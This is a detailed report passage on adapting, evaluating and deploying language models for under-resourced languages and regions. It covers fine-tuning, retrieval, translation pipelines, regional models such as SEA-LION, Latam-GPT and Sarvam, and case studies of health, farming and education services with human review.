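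A likely reason is that roofs and possessions are only a partial guide to a household's income, so a model that relies on them tends to predict incomes that are too close to the average. Suppose the average is 20,000 shillings a month and each prediction falls halfway between the household's true income and that average. The model would predict 14,000 shillings for a family earning 8,000, and 40,000 for one earning 60,000. If the premium is 3% of predicted income, the poor family pays 420 shillings instead of 240, while the rich one pays 1,200 instead of 1,800.

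Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues report that consultants had warned the government that the model was essentially unfixable. The authority maintains that its method is equitable and protects low-income households, according to *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026). A fairness test that compared men with women could easily miss this kind of error, because it affects poor people of both sexes. Finding it requires reliable data on family incomes, and the government presumably turned to predictions because it lacked that data for most families.

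## What adapting an existing model can and cannot change

Many of the errors described so far come from the model itself, and a developer can repair some of them without building a new model. These repairs take anywhere from an afternoon to months on large clusters of chips. In-context adaptation, which changes only the model's input, is quick and easy to undo. Changing the model's parameters, called in-weight adaptation, takes more time and computing power and can damage skills the model already had.

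### Changing what the model receives

The cheapest adaptation is a new instruction, which adds just a few tokens to each question but can draw only on what the model has already learned. New instructions were enough to stop Ren's Zanzibar assistant from telling nurses to see a doctor. Instructions can also set the language in which a model reasons. *DeepSEA* compared telling models to reason in English with telling them to reason in the language of the question. English worked as well or better for every model, and it helped most in under-represented languages. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the choice made almost no difference on school maths, so telling a model to reason in English matters mainly to organisations that use smaller models.

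A glossary is a list of terms with the developer's preferred translations or definitions, which the software adds to the question. It could have stopped the ASHABot pilot from turning "ASHA" into "hope". It can also help a model avoid confusing related languages. In Ilocano, a language of the Philippines, *lawas* means "week", but in Cebuano it means "body", and some models treated Ilocano maths problems as questions about health. Specialist terms are another common difficulty. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of factual knowledge about India, abandoned Google's translation services because they handled legal and political terms inconsistently.

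A glossary mainly requires time from someone who knows both the language and the subject. It doesn't help with terms that nobody thought to list, and it can impose the wrong meaning on a word that has two. For example, a rule that always leaves "ASHA" untranslated will fail when a health worker uses the word to mean "hope".

Retrieval, which ASHABot also uses, searches a set of local documents and gives the model the passages that best match the question. It can supply facts the model never learned, and if a ministry changes its vaccination schedule, it only has to replace a document. But somebody has to write and maintain those documents, and every passage adds tokens to the model's input.

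Retrieval fails when the search finds the wrong passage, or when the model departs from the right one. *DeepSEA* measured the second problem by asking models to copy an answer from a passage, then counting how often their answers appeared in it word for word. Gemini 3 Pro did best. The other four models did much worse in Burmese and Khmer than in most of the other languages. Some of these failures are harmless, because models often wrote numbers in Western digits where the passage used local ones. But a developer can't assume that a retrieval system that works in Indonesian will also work in Burmese.

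### Translating into English and back

A developer can also translate each question into English, have the model answer in English and translate the answer back. Suppose each translation preserves the meaning 95% of the time and the model answers 92% of English questions correctly. If the errors are independent:

share of right answers = 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.83

This beats a model that is 80% right when it works directly in the local language, but loses to one that is 88% right. The result depends heavily on the translation:

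| Each translation preserves the meaning | Right answers, if the model is 92% right in English |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 83% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 80% | 59% |

The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a confusing question may cause both the translator and the model to make mistakes. At 95% and 92%, the share of right answers could range from 82%, if the errors never coincide, to 92%, if they coincide as much as possible. The estimate of 83% is close to the worst case. It also assumes that every faulty translation makes the answer wrong, which is too strict.

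But 95% may be too high for some languages. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), the American chip company NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, an Indian research group, used frontier models to translate test questions into Indian languages and to check and correct the results. Native speakers then reviewed a sample of the translations that passed these checks and judged only 73.1% valid. The share ranged from 46.6% for Tamil to 95.9% for Nepali.

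Small wording errors matter more in exam questions than in ordinary conversation. Dropping "except" from "all of the following except", for example, reverses the answer. A missing word can also reverse the answer to a question about which medicines to avoid during pregnancy.

Writing in English first and then translating can still help weaker models. *DeepSEA* tested models on writing Southeast Asian-language summaries of English articles. SEA-LION v4, a model adapted for the region, scored 4.4 points higher in under-represented languages and 1.0 point higher in the others when it wrote the summary in English and then translated it. This task needed only one translation, so a service that also has to translate the question would probably gain less.

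### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning trains an existing model on examples of the answers a developer wants. It suits changes of tone, format or task, and can take from a few hundred examples to millions. The version described in *SEA-LION* (2025) used 16.8 million pairs of instructions and answers. Fine-tuning also reproduces flaws in its examples, as with the Indian face-recognition software that its makers retrained on images of film stars.

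Many developers reduce the cost with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction:

new weights = W + B × A

W is a large grid of numbers, or weights, inside the model, and B and A are two thin grids whose product is the same size as W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, the developer trains about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many.

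A small correction also limits *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on something new damages earlier skills because both depend on the same weights. According to *Cross-Lingual Transfer and Parameter-Efficient Adaptation in the Turkic Language Family* (2026), LoRA reduces this risk but does not remove it, especially when the new language requires large changes.

Adding vocabulary is a more invasive change. When AI Singapore, a national research programme, built SEA-LION v4.8 on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models, it kept their tokenizer. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that this tokenizer splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer did. The team concluded that more training text could not fully make up for this. Adding tokens to the vocabulary would reduce the number needed for the same text, but the model has no learned meaning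 for a new token. Adding 50,000 tokens to a model that represents each with 4,096 numbers creates about 205 million untrained weights at the input, and often as many again at the output. New vocabulary therefore needs a lot of further training to be useful.

*Continued pretraining* resumes the model's original task of predicting the next token, using billions of tokens of text in the new language. This can teach a model far more than fine-tuning can, but it also carries a greater risk of the model forgetting what it learned earlier.

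Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe measured that risk in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025). They continued training Llama 2, an open model from the American company Meta, on Basque text. They trained one version on Basque alone and another on a mixture that was 20% English. Both became about equally good at predicting Basque text. But on Basque test questions, the version with English scored 34.1% and the version without it scored 28.9%, hardly better than the original model's 27.4%.

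To find out why, the researchers used puzzles without instructions in any language, such as picking the largest of three numbers after seeing a few solved examples. The original model solved 44.7% of them. The Basque-only version dropped almost to zero within the first few steps of training and recovered to only 20.1%, while the version whose training included English finished at 43.4%. Training on Basque alone had evidently damaged the model's ability to work out a task from examples, which it also needed for the test questions.

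Including English in only the first tenth of the training worked about as well as including it throughout. With the newer Llama 3.1, which was already much better at Basque, the two versions scored within a point of each other. LoRA had the opposite weakness, preserving the puzzle-solving but barely improving the Basque answers.

SEA-LION v4.8 shows how much continued pretraining and fine-tuning can achieve together. On SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own test in seven languages, the larger model's average rose from 49.3 to 63.4. Its score rose from 5.0 to 31.4 in Burmese and from 21.8 to 56.4 in Tamil. The smaller model's average rose by only about 5 points, and some of its skills got worse in languages the team was targeting. Its knowledge score fell from 61.6 to 53.3 in Malay and from 63.3 to 55.5 in Vietnamese.

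If a language has too little training text, developers can translate text into it from another language. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat translated English documents into 22 Indian languages, producing about 2.8 trillion tokens. They compared two training mixtures, one made from existing public text and one that included the new translations. With the translations, a small model's score on school maths in Indian languages rose from 67.7 to 75.7, but its score on questions from Indian exams rose only from 63.2 to 64.5. This is expected, since translating an English document doesn't add any facts about India to it.

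The script people type in also matters. In the same project, a model trained on Malayalam in its own script scored 30.1% on school maths problems typed in Latin letters, while a model whose training included Malayalam in Latin letters scored 73.1%. The two training mixtures also differed in other ways.

Developers can sometimes recover skills a model lost during adaptation by blending its weights with the original model's. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports that one such blend, based on Google's Gemma 3, did best of the models compared on one test of questions about pictures, both for Southeast Asia and for other regions.

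### What training from scratch costs

Training from scratch gives a developer control over the data, the tokenizer and the design. Florez (2026), in *LatamGPT*, estimates the computing it takes with a standard formula:

computing = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes an estimated 8.4 × 10²³ operations, which Florez converts into 39 days on 128 NVIDIA H200 chips. The table compares this estimate with SEA-LION v4.8 and assumes each chip rents for $3 an hour.

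| Work | Chips and time | Chip-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the 30-billion-parameter SEA-LION | About 72 for 12 hours | 860 | $2,600 |
| Continued pretraining of the same model | 32 for 114 hours | 3,700 | $11,000 |
| Continued pretraining of the 120-billion-parameter SEA-LION | 32 for 187 hours | 6,000 | $18,000 |
| Training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch (estimate) | 128 for 39 days | 120,000 | $360,000 |

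These figures leave out staff, data and failed attempts, which can easily cost more than the chips. The figure in the last row is also too low because it is based on every chip running close to its advertised top speed. A real run would probably take several times as long.

A lack of text can be an even greater obstacle than a lack of money. Longpre and colleagues estimate that, for models with 2 billion parameters, training from scratch overtakes adaptation at 144 billion to 283 billion tokens. By their formula, the computing needed to reach that point grows with model size to the power 1.65, so the text needed grows with model size to the power 0.65. A model with 70 billion parameters would therefore need about ten times as much text, or roughly 1.4 to 2.9 trillion tokens. This extrapolates far beyond the models they tested, but few languages have close to that much text.

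### Regional models and their scores

Some models with a national or regional name are adapted imports.

| Model | Where it comes from | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION, recent versions | Singapore | Models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and NVIDIA |
| Latam-GPT | Chile and partners across Latin America | Meta's Llama 3.1 |
| Sarvam-M | India | Mistral Small, a French model |
| Sarvam 30B and 105B | India | From scratch |
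| Param-1, from BharatGen | India | From scratch |
| Jais | United Arab Emirates | From scratch in 2023; Llama 2 for some later versions |
| Apertus | Switzerland | From scratch |

SEA-LION v4 did well on AI Singapore's own test. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* reports that it ranked first in Tamil and Filipino and fourth overall among 55 models, while running on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. *DeepSEA*, by Google researchers, compared it with Gemma 3, the model it came from, and with Gemini 3 Pro, a frontier model from the same year. These are the scores in eight under-represented languages:

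| Task | Gemma 3 27B | SEA-LION v4 27B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 83.6 | 83.8 | 95.4 |
| Science | 71.5 | 71.5 | 84.3 |
| Questions about a passage | 73.9 | 74.4 | 77.6 |
| Summaries | 29.7 | 28.8 | 35.4 |
| Translation errors (lower is better) | 6.1 | 6.0 | 3.7 |

On these tasks, the adaptation made almost no difference. The tests are mostly translations from English, so they could miss gains in local knowledge. Any lead a SEA-LION version has also tends to be short-lived, because AI Singapore keeps moving to newer foreign models. In November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3, and that version led SEA-HELM among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters, according to *AI Singapore & Alibaba unveil regional model for 1,200 languages* (Knowles, 2025). Ten months later it published the versions built on NVIDIA's models.

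Latam-GPT appeared in February 2026. Its developers, led by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), continued training Llama 3.1 on roughly 230 billion words of regional text. They released the weights in June without any test results, so an independent researcher tested the model and published the results in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*.

| Test, in Spanish | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B |
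|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (104,847 questions on Latin American culture) | 39.5% | 37.6% | 31.3% |
| Trueque (500 questions on the same region) | 54.2% | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| MMLU-ProX (general knowledge and reasoning) | 45.8% | 61.5% | 82.9% |
| MGSM (school maths) | 78.8% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

On CHOCLO, which CENIA also created, Latam-GPT scored only about 2 points higher than Llama 3.1, which was already well ahead of Gemma 4 without the added regional text. The evaluation attributes Latam-GPT's lead to that text, but most of the lead over Gemma 4 may come from Llama's larger size, which gives it more room to store rare facts. On Trueque, the difference between Latam-GPT and Llama is small enough to be due to chance, and the newer Gemma was already far ahead when the Latam-GPT weights came out.

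Catastrophic forgetting is the most likely reason for the 16-point drop on general knowledge. Weaker fine-tuning than Meta's could also have contributed, but CENIA has not released the intermediate version needed to tell the two effects apart.

Sarvam's larger models are a better test of local design because the company trained them from scratch in India, the 30B model on 16 trillion tokens and the 105B on 12 trillion. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the 105B model won an average of 90% of comparisons with other models in Indian languages. Another AI model judged those comparisons, which used 110 English prompts translated into 22 languages.

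On general ability, Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave the larger model 18 points in April, compared with 33 for OpenAI's open model of similar size. By October, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat could compare a newer version of Sarvam 105B with Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with less than a third as many parameters:

| Test, in Indian languages | Sarvam 105B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
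| Indian exam questions (MILU 1.5) | 84.4 | 87.6 |
| Facts about India (IndicQuest v2) | 51.2 | 61.8 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 72.5 | 84.4 |
| Usefulness in conversation (IndiVibe) | 83.0 | 77.6 |
| Translation from English (Indic Translation Bench) | 81.5 | 58.7 |
| Translation from English (WMT24++) | 48.0 | 50.8 |

Sarvam leads in conversation, though on a test its own developer created, and the two translation tests give conflicting results. Sarvam's lower score on facts about India is more surprising, since local knowledge is one of the main arguments for building a local model. Gemma also did better in *VakyArth* (2026), a test of implied meaning in four Indian languages, scoring 0.86 to Sarvam's 0.77 on multiple-choice questions.

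The gap with newer closed models can be even larger. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tested models on turning questions into database queries. Averaged over five Indian languages, Sarvam 105B succeeded on 13% of the questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 44%. Both models did about 7 percentage points better in English, so training Sarvam 105B for Indian languages had not removed those languages' disadvantage relative to English.

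In an older comparison, *Inspect India Evals* (2026), Sarvam-M scored 60% on Indian cultural knowledge and Google's Gemma 2 scored 20%. But every score on that task is a multiple of ten, which suggests it had very few questions, and Gemma 2 was an old model by then.

Models from BharatGen, a government-funded Indian project, are harder to compare with other developers' models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that Indian developers mostly run their own tests and choose different ones. BharatGen reported results for Param-1 on MILU and a test of Indian culture, whereas Sarvam reported only IndiVibe results for its 105B model.

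Local developers have a clearer lead in speech. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) compared its own Indian speech-recognition system with two other Indian systems and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In Bengali, the best Indian system had a word error rate of 19.8% and Gemini had 24.7%. In Assamese, the rates were 18.5% and 23.2%. The two were almost level in Hindi. In Konkani, the rates were 53.5% and 80.9%, too high for either to be usable, though that test had only about 11 minutes of audio.

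### Whether to build a model or adapt one

Supporters of national and regional AI want control over the technology, assurance that it will remain available, and models with better local knowledge. At the launch of Latam-GPT, Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, said the project would make the region "an active and sovereign player in the economy of the future" (Marca Chile, 2026). In *How the Global South is reimagining the future of AI*, Sahasranamam describes India's pool of more than 34,000 publicly funded chips as a way for start-ups and researchers to train models they could not otherwise afford.

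The test results do little to support the argument from local knowledge. Latam-GPT gained about 2 points on one regional test, and Sarvam 105B trails a smaller Google model on facts about India. A local team can still do much better where global companies have made little effort, as the results for speech and Sarvam's Santali tokenizer show.

Control is a stronger argument, and test scores don't measure it. A government that relies on a model hosted abroad has to accept the owner's prices, rules and decisions about when to withdraw it. Downloading an open model removes much of this risk because the government can keep running its copy. But the government cannot inspect the original training data, and it still depends on a foreign company to release the next version. SEA-LION has used models from four companies, so it does not depend on any one of them. Training from scratch doesn't bring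 full independence either, because developers still rely on imported chips.

Sustaining a national model depends on money as much as on ownership, because without funding for a successor the model soon becomes outdated. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* argues that Latin America needs the political will to keep investing and institutions that can sustain the work. Latam-GPT received $550,000 from the region's development bank, according to Inside Telecom's *LatAm GPT Brings AI Portuguese, Spanish to Latin America*.

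The opposing view is that countries should use the best general model available and spend their money on local data and services. *Local Knowledge at a Price*, an earlier version of the Latam-GPT evaluation, argues that an adapted model inherits the limits of its base model and that newer models soon overtake it. Newer models also overtook the Swahili model that Jacaranda Health built for its maternal health service. A well-documented collection of regional text, by contrast, stays useful because developers can use it with any model, through retrieval or further training.

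The scores above mostly support this view for written text. But none of these comparisons included Gemma 4 with retrieval from Latam-GPT's regional text, so the claim that retrieval would work better than continued pretraining is plausible but untested. Collecting data is also harder to separate from building models than the argument suggests. The Latam-GPT project assembled its regional text, with permission, because it was building a model, and governments may be less willing to pay for a dataset alone.

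A health ministry that wants a better advice line this year should probably start with the best general model it can afford and spend most of its money on local documents, testing and staff. If it needs speech recognition in a language like Konkani, it may have to pay for new recordings and a local model. A country that wants its own engineers to be able to build models in ten years has a good reason to start training them now, even if the first few models score poorly. It should say openly that it is paying for skills and independence, and not expect its models to beat Google's.

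### What no change to the model can reach

Every technique described here, including training from scratch, changes only how well software does its assigned task. Telangana used Samagra Vedika to find families who should lose their ration cards. A more accurate version would make fewer mistakes about who owns a car, but it still wouldn't look for hungry families who had never received a card.

Improving a model does not help people who cannot access it. PROMPTS reaches mothers with basic phones, whom a smartphone app would not reach even if its Hausa model were perfect. In the Thai eye clinics, a new procedure for rejected photographs, rather than a new model, spared patients some of their journeys.

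Someone must also have the authority to correct a mistake. Officials in Telangana refused Bismillah Bee a ration card even after accepting that the software was wrong.

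## What context-aware development requires

Whatever model a service uses, its designers have to deal with problems such as phones without internet access, noisy classrooms and overworked nurses. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues give the most detailed account of how designers do this, based on interviews in June and July 2025 with ten AI developers and seven specialists in health, farming, education and law. The interviewees had worked on eight services that together covered seven countries and 18 languages. The names ReadAI and LegalTranslateAI, used below, are pseudonyms.

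| Service | What it does | Where | Scale in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTS | Answers pregnant women and new mothers by text message | Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria | 350,000 women |
| FarmerChat | Gives farming advice | Ethiopia, India, Kenya, Nigeria | 15,000 farmers |
| ASHABot | Answers community health workers | India | 5,000 health workers |
| ReadAI | Assesses how well children read aloud | Colombia, India | 5,000 children |
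| CataractBot | Answers patients before and after eye surgery | India | 2,000 patients |
| Shiksha Copilot | Drafts lesson plans | India | 1,100 teachers |
| VetBot | Advises farmers on sick animals | India | Under 500 users |
| LegalTranslateAI | Translates court judgments | Bangladesh, India | 120,000 judgments |

The researchers group the teams' decisions under six factors. *Language* covers whether the software interprets users correctly and writes text they can easily understand. *Institution* covers the rules, routines and support of bodies such as ministries and hospitals. *Safety* covers which mistakes to prevent and who checks for them. *Task* covers practical demands such as speed and background noise. *End-user demography* means the users' age, income, gender and ability to read. *Domain* is the specialist knowledge that determines whether an answer is correct. These factors overlap,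 so they are easier to follow in the order a team has to make its decisions.

The cases are rich in practical detail but can't show how often this approach succeeds, because the researchers chose only free, non-profit services that people were using, which left out projects that had collapsed. Two of the four authors had helped to build CataractBot, ASHABot and Shiksha Copilot. They took no part in the interviews, but their experience shaped the questions. Most of the services rely on imported models, and only ReadAI's developers trained their main model from scratch.

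### Agreeing on the problem with an institution

A team usually needs a ministry, school system or hospital to adopt its service, and each has its own rules. Indian teachers, for example, submit their lesson plans to supervisors as official records. So teachers would not use Shiksha Copilot's plans, however good, unless the plans followed the state's format.

An institution may also restrict the advice a system gives. The government of the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh promotes natural farming and does not want to encourage chemicals, so FarmerChat uses only the state's documents there. This keeps the service acceptable to the government, but a farmer who would do better with a pesticide is unlikely to learn about it from FarmerChat.

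In return, an institution can lend a service its reputation. Jacaranda Health signs a formal agreement with a county government before it introduces PROMPTS, and runs the service under the county's name, so mothers treat it as a government service. FarmerChat advertised on Facebook, where many farmers assumed anything free must be a scam. VetBot depended on volunteers and had no government partner. Its team found this a serious obstacle to growth, although the service was also new.

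Institutional support doesn't make a project's aim a good one, as Telangana's ration software showed. The people who will use the service may see the problem differently. The 17 interviewees included no mothers, farmers or patients, so the study gives only the builders' view of what users needed.

### Choosing a channel, and text or voice

Jacaranda chose text messages because of the phones its users had. Around 2020, more than half of them had phones without internet access, and those with smartphones had unreliable connections, according to *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior*. In India, where mobile data is fairly cheap, ASHABot and CataractBot use WhatsApp. WhatsApp would also have been easier for VetBot's farmers, but the process of setting up a business account with Meta, which owns WhatsApp, was so long that the developers made a web app instead.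 Shiksha Copilot began as a chatbot and became a web app because teachers needed to edit long documents.

People who struggle to type need a voice interface, which is not always possible to build. FarmerChat's language model could write Kikuyu, a major Kenyan language, but its team could not find software to transcribe spoken Kikuyu. VetBot's developers started with free software for speech, then switched to a paid service after users said its Tamil sounded like "foreign Tamil spoken on BBC Radio".

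Developers can't easily predict how people will prefer to enter their questions. Ramjee and colleagues logged 1,761 messages that 20 ASHAs sent to ASHABot over 107 days. The women recorded 470 as voice messages, typed only 251, and sent the other 1,040 by tapping follow-up questions that the software suggested. Tapping is quick, but the suggested questions may not have been the ones the women most needed to ask. One woman also sent nearly a third of all the messages, so the totals may not reflect typical use.

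### Recording data where people will use the system

ReadAI marks the mistakes Indian children make when reading aloud in Hindi or Marathi. Existing speech software was designed for adults and did badly with children. It also tends to correct mistakes, because it relies on which words are likely as well as on the sounds. If a child reads "the cow eats grass" as "the cow eats glass", the software may well write "grass". That helps someone dictating a message, but a reading test has to record the mistake. ReadAI's developers therefore built a model that relies more on sound and less on likely wording.

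To train the speech model, the team and its partners collected about 2,500 hours of speech from 180,000 children, an average of 50 seconds each. Trained staff labelled recordings, and 2,900 volunteers spent a total of 475 hours labelling another 33,000 samples. The team could not record everywhere, so it chose districts that together covered a wide range of mother tongues, including ten in the state of Uttar Pradesh. It recorded both girls and boys because speech models are sensitive to differences between their voices.

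ReadAI's team first used noise-cancelling microphones to get clean recordings. The model performed poorly in the noisy places where staff test children, and the team had to collect its data again. A short trial in ordinary schools would probably have revealed the problem sooner, whereas more clean recordings would not have solved it. FarmerChat's team recorded farmers in their fields to avoid this problem. Google's eye-screening model, trained on high-quality scans, had a similar weakness in Thai clinics.

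ReadAI runs on the assessor's device, so it avoids delays and works without a connection. Assessors can overrule its marks, and the developers use these corrections to improve the model. By mid-2025, ReadAI had about 5,000 users, compared with the 180,000 children who had supplied recordings, so the effort will be worthwhile only if many more schools adopt the tool.

### Deciding which sources to trust

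A medical or farming service needs agreed sources for its answers, but official documents can contradict each other. In ASHABot's pilot, field workers asked 374 questions and marked nine answers as wrong. Three of these errors arose because government-approved documents disagreed, for example on doses. Doctors had to decide which answers were correct, and the developers set the software to prioritize recent updates.

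Sources also go out of date. When Rajasthan introduced a payment for families with a baby girl, ASHABot could not answer questions about it until specialists noticed the gap and added the policy. A correct and current document doesn't help if the software retrieves the wrong part of it. VetBot gave farmers treatments for goats when they asked about lambs, because the Tamil for lamb, *semmari aadu*, contains the word for goat, *aadu*.

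Some local knowledge is too detailed for a central team to supply. Shiksha Copilot's specialists divided the state of Karnataka into northern, southern and coastal regions, which differ in food, climate and dialect. The software generates examples for several regions, and each teacher picks the ones her pupils will recognise. VetBot's developers tried adding Tamil farmers' different words for "fever" to the model's instructions. They gave up as such cases multiplied and asked farmers to use standard Tamil, so the farmers again had to adapt to the software.

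### Deciding which questions go to a person

PROMPTS had people answering questions before it had AI to help them. According to IDRC, Canada's International Development Research Centre, Jacaranda meant to send mothers one-way messages but set up a two-way service by mistake, and noticed only when mothers began texting back. It then had to set up a helpdesk quickly.

The team later labelled about 100,000 of the mothers' helpdesk messages by hand and used them to train a classifier, a small model that sorts messages but doesn't answer them. Ready-made classifiers had failed because many mothers mix English with a local language in the same message.

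The classifier identifies each message's topic and scores its emergency risk. The software sends high-risk messages to the helpdesk and most of the others to a language model. Another AI check compares the model's answer with the mother's question before the answer goes out. For a new language such as Hausa, staff review the answers until the developers trust them.

AI handled about 80% of the roughly 12,000 daily questions. Accounts differ on which questions it may answer. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues report that medical questions went directly to people, but Jacaranda later wrote for MIT Solve that the model answers common health questions and passes on the riskier ones.

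The 80% figure measures workload, not safety. If 2% of the 12,000 questions are urgent and the classifier catches 95% of those, 12 urgent questions a day still go to the language model. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also send more routine questions to the helpdesk, so staff might take longer to reach the urgent ones.

Passing questions to people works only if they can reply in time. CataractBot and ASHABot shared several developers but got very different results from their experts. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) followed CataractBot for 24 weeks at an eye hospital in Bangalore.

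| | CataractBot | ASHABot |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Surgery patients and their relatives | Health workers, often on behalf of a patient |
| Who replies | Five doctors and two patient coordinators | 15 nurse-midwives |
| What they receive | Every answer, to check | Questions the software could not answer |
| Replies needed | One | At least three that agree |
| If nobody replies | A second expert gets the question after three hours, and both get a reminder after six | The health worker waits or asks elsewhere |
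| Result | Experts checked 92% of answers | Agreed answers to 19 of 264 questions |

CataractBot's arrangement suited both patients and experts. Patients received an answer in about nine seconds, marked as unverified, and an expert's assessment followed. Patients expected doctors to be busy, and the doctors had already been supporting patients on WhatsApp. The workload was also light, at about 12 messages a day across all seven experts. In an earlier study with 49 patients and relatives, *CataractBot* (2024), participants said they trusted the service because doctors and coordinators checked it.

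ASHAs usually needed an answer straight away, but the nurse-midwives had their own patients and accepted only 1,491 of ASHABot's 6,915 requests for help. A single reply took 31 hours on average and an agreed answer took 59, although a few very late replies probably inflate both figures. Questions received only 2.3 replies on average, so most never reached the required three. Accepting a single reply would have been faster, but the team wanted several because nurse-midwives are not doctors and may have gaps in their knowledge.

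Expert review can also improve a system over time. A senior surgeon chose which corrections to add to CataractBot's documents, and the share of answers that experts marked "accurate and complete" rose from 65.6% in the first four weeks to 84.6% in the last four. Part of the rise may reflect easier questions or less careful checking. The additions introduced conflicting advice from different doctors.

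### What human review costs

Human review takes more staff time as the number of users grows. If PROMPTS staff spent five minutes on each of the 2,400 questions a day that AI did not handle, they would need 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour shifts. Reviewing all 12,000 daily questions would take 125 shifts. CataractBot's experts aim to review all of their questions, but they have far fewer.

*Jacaranda Health*, a profile of the organisation by the Mulago Foundation, one of its funders, put the total cost of PROMPTS at about $2.50 per mother in September 2025. Kenyan counties paid 10% of this and philanthropy paid the rest. Jacaranda hoped to reduce the cost to $1.50 in 2026, mainly through cheaper computing, messaging and enrolment. The counties' current 25 cents would still cover only a sixth of that.

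Teachers do much of the reviewing for Shiksha Copilot in advance, checking about 800 lesson plans for each of six grades, or 4,800 plans in every state. At 15 minutes each, that is 1,200 hours, or 30 weeks of full-time work for one person. They have to repeat the review whenever the curriculum changes, and a specialist on the project said this threatens its long-term future.

### How many cases a local test needs

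Most of the eight teams judged their models' language skills informally, but FarmerChat's team collected recordings of farmers' questions with correct transcripts and tested every new speech-recognition model on them. In scoring the models, the team added an extra penalty for mistakes in farming terms, which made up about a fifth of the farmers' vocabulary. An ordinary test would count mistaking "mushroom" for "masoor", a red lentil, as one wrong word, but that mistake could ruin the advice.

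The necessary size of such a test depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, at 95% confidence, a team needs about this many cases:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For an error rate of about 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, n = 3.8416 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03², which rounds up to 385. If software gets 10% of 385 cases wrong, its true error rate is probably between 7% and 13%.

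| Purpose of the test | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| Estimate a 10% error rate to within 5 points | 139 |
| Estimate it to within 3 points | 385 |
| Estimate it to within 1 point | 3,458 |
| Detect that one group's rate is 15% and another's is 10% (80% chance of success) | About 685 |

Before ASHABot's launch, one doctor reviewed 63 of its answers and another reviewed 100. Samples of this size can reveal a serious fault but can hardly distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one.

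Several cases from one person are also worth less than the same number from different people. If 20 farmers each supply 20 recordings, the software may fail on nearly everything one of them says because of his accent. Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases per person and ρ measures how alike one person's cases are, with 0 meaning no more alike than cases from different people. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 400 recordings provide about as much information as 138 independent ones. Recording 400 farmers once each would be a far better test.

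Detecting rare but dangerous mistakes requires much larger samples. If a team finds none in n answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. After a test of 300 answers with no dangerous mistakes, the rate could therefore still be 1%. At 12,000 questions a day, that would be up to 120 dangerous answers daily.

A team comparing men and women from two castes would need four groups of 385 cases, or 1,540 in total, which would take a doctor about 130 hours at five minutes each. None of the eight projects did anything similar. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues report that subtler harms, such as caste and cultural bias, "received no attention due to limited time and resources". But 130 hours is little work compared with collecting 2,500 hours of children's speech, so a lack of time and resources is probably only part of the explanation. Few services record caste, and local developers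 may be no more likely than foreign ones to look for a bias that doesn't affect them.

### Starting small and staying up to date

Some faults appear only when real people use a service, so a small launch limits the harm. ASHABot's team assumed that health workers who already used WhatsApp would need little training. The team found that the workers' digital skills varied widely, and it provided training when it expanded to a new district. FarmerChat's team discovered how its software confused similar-sounding words only after farmers with different accents began to use it.

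After launch, teams have to keep replacing both documents and models. Commercial models later overtook Jacaranda's own Swahili model, but a developer told the researchers that waiting a year for better commercial models could have left hundreds of thousands of mothers' questions unanswered. The labelled messages also remain useful. Several teams kept the parts of their systems separate so that they could change the speech software or the language model without rebuilding everything else.

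### Whether mothers and patients benefit

A well-designed service can still fail to improve anyone's health. The best evidence on PROMPTS comes from a trial of 6,139 women at 40 Kenyan health facilities, described by Innovations for Poverty Action. Researchers randomly chose some facilities to invite pregnant women to join PROMPTS, while the others gave usual care. The share of women who had the recommended number of postnatal check-ups was 17% higher, in relative terms, at facilities that offered the service. Women there also learned more about danger signs during pregnancy, but not about those after birth or in newborns.

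*Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* reports that its study period began in November 2021, before the AI service launched in 2023, the date given by Varuvel Dennison and colleagues. The trial is therefore good evidence for the text messages and the helpdesk, but it can't show whether AI answers work as well as those from staff. The Mulago Foundation says Jacaranda still needs a stronger case that PROMPTS reduces deaths.

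Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, tested the AI more directly. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of Penda's patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their work, with local instructions but no changes to the model.

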